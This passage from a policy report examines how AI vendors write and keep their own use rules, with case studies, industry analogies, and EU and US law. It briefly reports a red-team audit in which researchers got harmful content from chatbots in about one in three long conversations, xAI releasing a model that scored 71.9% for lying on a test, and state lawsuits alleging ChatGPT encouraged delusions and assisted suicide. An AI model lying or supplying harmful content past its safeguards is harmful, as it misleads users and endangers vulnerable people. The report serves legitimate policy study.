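Altman defended the plan as a matter of personal freedom, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 if the company could not confidently confirm their age, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026.

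On 26 March 2026, news broke that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved ChatGPT's adult mode. Staff and investors had objected, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*. The Financial Times, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, reported fears that sexual chats would encourage "unhealthy attachments" to AI and reach minors.

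The age checks were also making too many mistakes, and one adviser warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach", according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Even a small error rate matters at ChatGPT's size, because a check that mistook one teenager in twenty for an adult would let in 50,000 of every million teenagers.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It was also refocusing on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app, Sora, a few days earlier, as TechSpot reported. Both could be true. Reassuring research could bring the feature back if OpenAI was mainly worried about harm, but it may not matter much if the company mainly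 wanted its engineers to work on business products.

### The five cases compared

| | Police facial recognition | Google and weapons | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Grok's images | OpenAI's adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Amazon allowed police use | No weapons pledge in 2018, or after February 2025 | Terms banned mass surveillance of civilians | Policy banned sexualised images of minors | Current policy does not ban erotica about adults |
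| Who raised the problem | Civil rights groups, staff, investors | Staff | Staff, then The Guardian | Researchers, the press, governments | Staff, investors, advisers |
| Who decided | Each company's management | Management | Management, during an outside law firm's review | X, under investigation | Management |
| Time taken | Two years of objections, then about two weeks | Protest succeeded within 2018 and failed in 2026 | 50 days from the article | About three weeks | Five months from announcement to hold |
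| What changed | Sales to police stopped or paused | Maven contract not renewed; pledge published | Some storage and AI services withdrawn | Block on editing real people into revealing clothing | Launch shelved |
| Did it last? | Amazon's ban has no end date but exempts the FBI | Pledge lasted over six years | No announced reversal; other sales continue | Ban still in the policy; block depends on local law | On hold, not cancelled |

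### Principle, money or pressure?

Some of Microsoft's decisions seem to follow from principle. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had refused to support mass surveillance of civilians for more than two decades. If so, the principle explains what Microsoft did once it had the evidence, but not why a newspaper had to find that evidence. Principle also seems the best explanation for why Microsoft turned away a California police department, because there is no sign that anyone outside the company had complained. Microsoft says its internal reviews led it to believe that facial recognition needed laws, according to Biometric Update.

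The timing of the other decisions is evidence against principle as the explanation. Rekognition was no worse at identifying people of colour in June 2020 than in May, and Amazon's employees had been complaining about its bias since 2018. Google changed its position on weapons although the moral arguments about them had hardly changed. A company with a constant principle will change course only if it learns new facts or stands to lose more or less by acting on that principle, so something other than the principle has to explain the change.

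Most of the decisions contradict the explanation that companies follow their **commercial interest**, if that means only the revenue from the disputed use. Google gave up a lucrative relationship in 2018, IBM left a whole line of business, Microsoft switched off services that a customer was paying for, and OpenAI abandoned a feature that some people would have bought. If commercial interest also includes reputation, recruitment, lawsuits and everything else that might eventually affect profits, the explanation fits whatever a company does, and no evidence could count against it.

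Companies appear to have given up a small source of revenue when it threatened a larger one. Amazon had only two police departments in its 2018 pilot, and Microsoft cut off one unit's services but kept the ministry as a customer. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports a belief that Microsoft feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where it stored some of the ministry's data. OpenAI shelved its adult mode while it was moving towards business customers and coding tools, and those customers may not want to buy from a company known for erotica. None of these companies has published such a calculation, so the motive is inferred from their actions.

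In every case the company changed course after someone had objected publicly or inside the firm. That is weaker evidence that pressure works than it seems, because controversial uses attract objections whether or not the company changes course. Amazon resisted objections for two years, Google ignored those of a thousand employees, and Microsoft has kept selling to the Israeli ministry despite an encampment, shareholder campaigns and a joint letter from EFF, Amnesty International and three other groups.

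Pressure can also push a company towards fewer limits. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, for example, gave Google a reason to sign. Vergnolle reports that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly, which could weaken the pressure on X.

In these cases, the successful campaigns had either a written ban to cite or a regulator behind them. Microsoft acted on a specific allegation that matched an existing ban, so it was hard to dispute that the use was forbidden if the allegation was true. X acted two days after Ofcom opened a case that could cost it a tenth of its revenue. Google's employees had neither a written ban nor a regulator to support their campaign in 2026.

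Rivals' decisions may matter just as much. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stepped back from police facial recognition in the same month, so none of them risked losing customers to the other two, though smaller specialist firms could still sell to the police. In 2026, Google would have been almost alone in refusing. The same petition might have had a better chance before OpenAI signed.

No single explanation fits all five cases. The one that fits best is that principles and published rules determine which demands a company finds hard to reject, while pressure and money determine whether it acts on them. But this explanation was devised after the fact and would have been poor at forecasting. Someone who applied it to Amazon in 2019 would have seen clear evidence of bias, unhappy staff and worried investors, and might well have predicted a ban a year too early.

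### Can staff hold a company to its rules?

Employees often know about a problem before outsiders do. Amazon employees raised concerns about Rekognition two years before the company acted, and Microsoft employees raised concerns about Israel's use of Azure months before The Guardian's article. A company also finds it harder to dismiss engineers who understand the product than a campaign group that doesn't.

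Employees' influence depends on what they know and how easily the company can replace them. Google's secrecy left employees knowing less, and layoffs made them easier to replace. Employees who protest also risk losing their jobs. Microsoft dismissed employees over the Israel protests, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army's use of Azure*.

Microsoft has since created a reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, where employees can anonymously raise concerns about how the company develops or supplies its technology. Using it is safer for an engineer than protesting in public, and the company could learn about a problem before a journalist does. But the company receives and interprets the reports and keeps them private, so ignoring one is less embarrassing than ignoring a petition.

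Staff protest can still work, despite Google's case. OpenAI's employees helped stop the adult mode in 2026, though with support from investors. They also objected to the company's agreement with the Pentagon that February, as did customers, some of whom boycotted ChatGPT. At least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened parts of it. The protesters didn't stop the deal, but they got the stronger clause on surveillance within days of the original signing.

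Even successful protests reflect what employees care about, and employees may care less about some people than others. Thousands of engineers objected to drones, but far fewer are likely to sign a petition about software that wrongly rejects insurance claims, even if it hurts more people.

### How much can five cases show?

These disputes are famous because journalists, employees or regulators made them public, so they are a biased sample for judging how much publicity matters. When a company quietly turns down a customer, the public usually doesn't find out. The public knows about the California refusal because Microsoft chose to disclose it, and about Google's ethics review of the drone contest because reporters saw internal records. Quiet approvals also go unreported, and they may be more common than quiet refusals.

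Publicized reversals can make outside pressure look more important than it is, because the public doesn't see the uses a vendor refuses on its own. Suppose two vendors each consider 100 doubtful uses in a year. The first refuses 30 on principle and approves 70, while the second approves all 100. Newspapers expose five of each vendor's approved uses, and each vendor drops four of them. The public sees five scandals and four reversals at each vendor, and might conclude that only pressure works. That would be right about the second vendor but wrong about the first, which made 30 of its 34 refusals without any publicity.

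Five prominent disputes therefore can't show how often companies follow their principles or what usually changes their minds, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Grok generated images that a written policy banned, so a ban doesn't guarantee that a product won't do what it forbids. Google deleted its pledge, so a public promise doesn't necessarily bind a company for good. Project Maven shows that a company can give up military revenue because its staff object.

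## How well do voluntary rules work?

Researchers have scored many AI companies on the same promises, which gives a better estimate of how often self-governance works than a handful of famous disputes. Other industries have also tried voluntary rules for decades. The results are mostly disappointing, although there are good arguments for letting companies write their own rules.

### Why let companies write the rules?

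Vendors know their products best. Anthropic saw from accounts on its service that propaganda offices were using Claude to run invented news sites, and wrote a rule against networks of such sites. Legislators would have learned of the problem later, quite possibly from Anthropic.

Companies can also act quickly. X blocked Grok from generating images that undress real people about three weeks after such images began to spread, and Ofcom was still investigating nine months later. They can correct their mistakes fairly quickly. OpenAI took about a year to narrow its rule on licensed advice, and a legislature might have taken much longer to amend a statute with the same flaw.

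A use policy applies wherever the vendor has customers, without governments having to negotiate a treaty. Anthropic's ban on tracking Ruth Adler, for example, is the same in Oslo and Lagos. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists this consistency across borders as an advantage of voluntary measures, along with the freedom to try different approaches.

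Finally, a company can refuse to support things that a government couldn't or shouldn't ban. Anthropic forbids erotica about consenting adults. An American law that did the same would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Switching vendors is also much easier than moving to another country to escape a law, which helps a novelist who dislikes Anthropic's rule but unfortunately also helps a stalker whose request was refused.

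### Four conditions

These advantages are worth little if companies abandon their rules when the rules become expensive. Whether they do so depends largely on four conditions.

**The company must be able to see violations.** A vendor can't enforce a rule on a downloaded model or a classified network if it doesn't know what users do there. The public also needs some way to check the vendor. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that vendors increasingly share information privately, which may help a government but doesn't inform anyone else.

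**The company gains from compliance.** A vendor that keeps its rules may attract cautious customers, keep staff who would otherwise leave, and avoid lawsuits or new legislation. These incentives are weakest when the victims aren't customers. Adler pays the vendor nothing, so it loses no revenue from her by letting a recruiter track her.

A voluntary rule works better when the company can't drop it once it becomes hard to follow. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure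 to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but his account suggests that a strict promise can tempt a company to misjudge the facts to avoid having to break it. Anthropic made the change in public, so publicity alone doesn't keep a rule in place.

**Rivals don't profit from breaking the rule.** Suppose two vendors, A and B, both forbid customers to track people without consent. Some customers want to do this and would move all their business to a vendor that allowed it. If both vendors allowed it, they would share that business, but scandals would drive other customers away from both. The table shows invented figures for each vendor's yearly profit, in millions of dollars.

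| | B keeps the ban | B drops the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| **A drops the ban** | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps the ban, A earns 10 by keeping it too and 13 by dropping it. If B drops the ban, A earns 4 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it too. So A earns more by dropping the ban whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both vendors therefore drop it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

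Two things could lead vendors to keep the ban without a regulator. The first is concern for future earnings. If A drops the ban, it gains an extra 3 in the first year. If B then drops its ban in response, A earns 3 less every year than if both had kept the ban, so A is worse off overall by the end of the third year. But B can respond only if it notices, and it may not if A has waived the ban in a private contract. The second is demand from customers. If keeping the ban brought in an extra 4 from hospitals and banks that care about privacy, each vendor would earn more by keeping it, whatever the other did.

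AI companies have used the dilemma to explain their own decisions. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some of them had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

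A promise that depends on competitors can be made in good faith. In the example, "I'll keep the ban if you do" is a sensible offer because it could get both vendors to 10. But someone has to check that both are keeping it, and a company that never intended to pause can make the same offer without giving anything up.

### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting the models' trained parameters from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Klyman and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

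On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Two of the indicators directly concern use policies. All the companies except Apple had published a list of inappropriate uses for their models. But only Google and the start-up Inflection had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse, adequate resources or the authority to act. Publishing a list costs very little, but to enforce it a company has to pay staff every year and turn some customers away.

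The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their trained parameters, but a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

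The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising the White House anything, and Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't signed. The White House made the question harder to answer by not setting up any way to monitor the companies.

Other promises were easier to check. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and anyone can look for the documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published one.

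Twelve companies did publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

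A precise commitment is easier to check, but a company can still ignore it. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and nobody outside xAI could delay the release. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

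OpenAI had a similar dispute over the meaning of its framework. In February 2026 it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

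The Future of Life Institute's index covers more companies and more kinds of promise. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are better read as informed opinion than as measurement, because the experts could weight the indicators as they liked and companies got credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence. The finding about weakened pause promises is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the documents. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

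Most of this evidence concerns catastrophic risks, so it doesn't show how well vendors apply their rules on ordinary misuse. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) address that question more directly in *Online Harms AI Audit*. In May and June 2026, they tried to get harmful content from four popular chatbots over long conversations and succeeded in about one in three attempts. When they put the same request to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation at the start, and ChatGPT fell in between.

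The researchers were trying hard to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary users would presumably get harmful answers less often. But someone determined to cause harm can also work hard at it, and can try all four chatbots. Claude's refusals would do little to protect Adler from a user who could get the same help from Gemini.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The chemical industry has a much longer record with voluntary rules. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust chemical companies in general. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes emerge in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code, Responsible Care, and required all its members to follow it.

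Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for reducing pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did.

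King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type, and measured how much each company improved from year to year.

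Members improved no faster than non-members. In some of the analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a good label, a problem economists call adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main threats to self-regulation, along with moral hazard (signing up and then making little effort) and free riding on others' efforts.

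Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during the period. A member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked, and only a comparison with non-members reveals the mistake. An AI vendor that credits its use policy for a fall in misuse needs a similar comparison.

The study measured toxic emissions but not accidents or workers' safety, where the codes may have done more good. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier. The Duke Chronicle (2002) reported that the association had since replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits the research with a direct role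 in improving Responsible Care.

Nuclear power companies did better. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in safety that followed.

INPO inspectors evaluate every American nuclear plant every two years, spending two weeks watching how the staff work, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, who are hard to fool because they know what to look for.

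Nuclear companies also had stronger reasons to cooperate. Under the federal law on nuclear liability, every operator may have to contribute to the costs of a serious accident at any plant. A company that runs its own plant safely can still lose money through a competitor's carelessness, so it wants that competitor inspected. A plant outside INPO would also be almost impossible to insure, according to Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power.

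INPO also has the backing of a government regulator. Twice, INPO gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plant itself and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Government regulation also made competition weaker than in most industries, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers.

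INPO's success is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure, because every American nuclear plant is a member and there are no outsiders to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, so some of the improvement probably came from that.

Vendors' use policies resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO. Each vendor judges its own compliance, no regulator has to approve the rules, vendors don't insure each other, and competition is intense. A scandal at one company may hurt the reputation of the others, but that was also true of chemical companies, and it wasn't enough. King and Lenox suggest this is because companies worried mainly about their industry's reputation can try to improve it without fixing the underlying problem.

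### Cooperation backed by a threat

INPO's relationship with the commission fits a theory from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that regulators can both trust companies and punish them, and should start with persuasion and become tougher only if a company refuses to cooperate.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator talks to the company and offers advice. The next levels are warning letters, then fines, then criminal charges. At the top, the regulator suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Starting gently saves money and avoids antagonising companies that would have complied anyway, but it works because the company knows the regulator could impose harsher penalties.

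The earlier example of two vendors shows how large the threat has to be. Suppose a regulator can fine either vendor $8 million for dropping the ban on tracking, and has a 50% chance of catching it. The expected fine is $4 million, so a vendor that drops the ban earns an average of $9 million instead of $13 million if its rival keeps the ban, and $3 million instead of $7 million if its rival drops it too. Keeping the ban earns $10 million or $4 million, so it is now the better choice in both cases. If the chance of getting caught falls below 37.5%, the expected fine is less than the $3 million a vendor gains by dropping the ban, and the dilemma returns. Even a large fine therefore does little unless the regulator has inspectors to catch violations.

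Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules but a regulator has to approve them and can punish violations. This would preserve much of what is good about self-governance, since Anthropic could still use what it knows about propaganda networks. But it would have to persuade the regulator before deleting the rule.

A regulator may become too friendly with the companies it supervises. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, join negotiations, and be able to take a company to court if the regulator did nothing. If a vendor and a regulator agreed to allow the recruiting firm's tracker, a privacy group could then challenge the decision on behalf of people like Adler.

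A government can also misuse the threat of penalties. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with severe penalties to make it drop two limits, one of which protected Americans from mass surveillance. Responsive regulation needs penalties that the law defines in advance and courts can review. Otherwise companies will learn to satisfy whoever holds power, regardless of their published rules.

The theory also implies that voluntary rules will weaken if companies stop expecting regulation. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so they relied partly on companies expecting those regulations. In March 2026 a different administration recommended overriding state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause a month earlier, so the recommendation can't explain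 that decision, but it gives other companies less reason to keep their promises.

### Can an outside board hold a company to its rules?

A company that doesn't want a regulator can appoint an outside board to judge it. Google, the police equipment maker Axon and Meta have all tried this, but gave their boards very different powers.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council of outside experts to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

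The employees' complaint was reasonable, since people they thought James had wronged would have had no say in the council's advice. But Google could also reasonably argue that a council on contested moral questions should include conservatives. Google had no elections to settle who got a seat, as a legislature does, so it relied on its own judgement and abandoned the council when that judgement proved unpopular.

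**Axon** makes Tasers and body cameras. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and the following year accepted its advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

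The resignations may have helped, though many other people were criticising the plan at the same time. The members could resign only once, and after they left, Axon no longer had to explain its next project to them.

Meta's Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. If it rules that a post on Facebook or Instagram should come down or go back up, Meta has to comply unless that would break the law. Meta must also respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations, but it can reject them. The board gets its money from a trust that Meta can't take back.

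In 2023 the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend the accounts.

The board has also dealt with AI images. An Instagram user reported an AI-generated nude that resembled an Indian public figure, but Meta's system automatically closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. Meta took the image down only after the board selected the case, and in 2024 the board ruled that leaving it up had been wrong. The case helped one woman and drew attention to a flaw in Meta's system, but the board decides only a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals.

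| | Google's council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Nine days in 2019 | From 2018 until most members resigned in 2022 | Since 2020 |
| Powers | Advice | Advice | Binding rulings on individual posts; advice on policy |
| Funding | No separate fund announced | Axon | A trust, to which Meta had committed $280 million by 2022 |
| Effect | None | No facial recognition on body cameras in 2019; helped stop the drones in 2022 | Meta removes or restores posts and adopts some recommendations |

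Meta's board is the strongest of the three because Meta gave up some control over both its decisions and its money. But it kept control of the rules. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its policy on hateful conduct without first asking the board for advice. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily, but couldn't reverse the changes.

An AI vendor could set up a similar board for its use policy. The board might hear selected appeals from banned users, or review exceptions for governments before they take effect. To be useful, it would need access to private contracts and to records of how staff reached their decisions. It would also need a say over changes to the policy, since a vendor that lost a case could otherwise rewrite the rule.

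However, a board wouldn't solve the problem of competition. If vendor A's board upheld the ban on tracking, customers who wanted to track people could still go to vendor B. An industry-wide board could apply the same rule to both, but only if both joined and neither could leave after a ruling it disliked. The companies with the weakest rules have the least reason to join. No board could have ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people unless xAI had agreed in advance to obey it.

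## What does the law require, and what can only outside bodies do?

A legislature can set rules without a company's agreement. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

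A company that offers a general image generator breaks the new rules if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Restrictions in a use policy can count as one safeguard, but the safeguards together must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the abuse. A written ban like the one that already applied to Grok would not be enough by itself. The rules cover only images that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, which leaves out a tool that puts a stranger into a bikini.

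### What the EU bans, and what it has postponed

The two new bans join the eight in Article 5 of the AI Act that have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks any of them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on an independent site about the Act.

Several of the older bans have close counterparts in vendors' policies. The table compares those policies with the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

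| Practice | Article 5 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Banned if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | Banned, with no harm threshold | Banned if it impairs decision-making, with no harm threshold |
| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Banned without those conditions | Banned "without notification or their consent" |
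| Predicting crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality | Nearly the same wording | Predictive policing banned |
| Face databases | No untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV | None without consent | No collecting biometric data without permission |
| Reading emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Nearly the same wording | Banned everywhere, with similar exceptions |
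| Sorting people by biometric data | Banned for inferring race, politics, religion, sexuality and similar traits | Banned for inferring any sensitive attribute | The Act's list of traits, word for word |
| Live biometric identification in public | Banned for law enforcement, with three exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned if it tracks people without consent |

Anthropic lists the same traits as the Act in the same order, including "trade union membership", which an American company writing from scratch would be unlikely to include. Anthropic and OpenAI usually drop the Act's qualifications, which makes their bans broader. For example, the Act lets an employer have a model rate applicants' patience unless the score leads to unfair treatment. OpenAI forbids classifying people by "personal traits", so on a literal reading the employer can't use its models this way at all.

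Anthropic's rule on social scoring is weaker than the Act's. A landlord who tells his tenants that he scores their social behaviour seems to satisfy Anthropic's clause by notifying them, but he could still break EU law. Doing so would also break Anthropic's general ban on illegal uses, but he would have to know the Act to realise it.

The bigger difference is who grants exceptions. Under Article 5, police may use live biometric identification in public only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if approval is refused they must stop and delete everything. They must also notify two regulators. OpenAI can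 make exceptions to its ban too, but it decides alone and doesn't promise to report them to anyone.

Article 5 still leaves plenty to interpret. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on the bans aren't binding.

The Act permits other sensitive uses, which it classes as "high-risk", but attaches duties to them. They include AI for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must put competent people in charge of that oversight and inform those affected.

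Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. EU legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before the deadline, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A recruiting firm could therefore use a tool released in November 2027 for years without having to meet the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

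The delay is a good argument for vendors' own rules. Anthropic already holds its customers to a stricter rule on human review and disclosure in hiring than the AI Act's high-risk provisions will impose before the end of 2027.

### When a company's promise becomes an obligation

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company misleads its customers. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, a deception case ordinarily needs a claim, omission or promise that would probably mislead reasonable consumers and that matters to their decisions.

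AI products have no exemption from laws against deceiving customers. Sayyed (2026) cites recent cases over false claims about what AI could do, including one against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". On 27 August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

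If a vendor tells parents that trained staff review every threat against a child, but it dismissed those staff a year ago, the FTC would have a good case for deception, because the claim is specific, false and likely to affect the parents' choice. A ban on tracking people would be harder to use as the basis for a case, because it tells customers what they may not do and doesn't promise that the vendor will catch everyone who disobeys. If the vendor secretly waived the ban for one recruiting firm, it might have misled its other customers, but the FTC would have to show that the waiver mattered to them. The harm to Ruth Adler wouldn't be enough by itself to prove deception.

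Deception law therefore makes companies more honest about their rules but doesn't require them to adopt good ones. It may even discourage vendors from making specific promises, since they can be held liable for breaking them.

The FTC has also retreated from holding toolmakers responsible for what their customers do. In 2024 it barred Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, from offering a service that probably helped people write false reviews. It set that order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The agency said it was wrong to condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which the agency was to review its past orders and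 consider changing any that unduly burden AI innovation.

This retreat doesn't protect a company that lies about its own product, as the Cox case shows. The FTC is also still investigating the largest vendors. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

States have their own consumer-protection laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their complaints allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants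 to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

The allegations are unproven, and the outcome may depend largely on how specific OpenAI's assurances were. If the states win, a company could be liable for creating a general impression of safety even if it followed every rule in its use policy. If OpenAI wins because its assurances were too vague to count as promises, other vendors would have a reason to keep theirs vague.

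### Laws for the most powerful models

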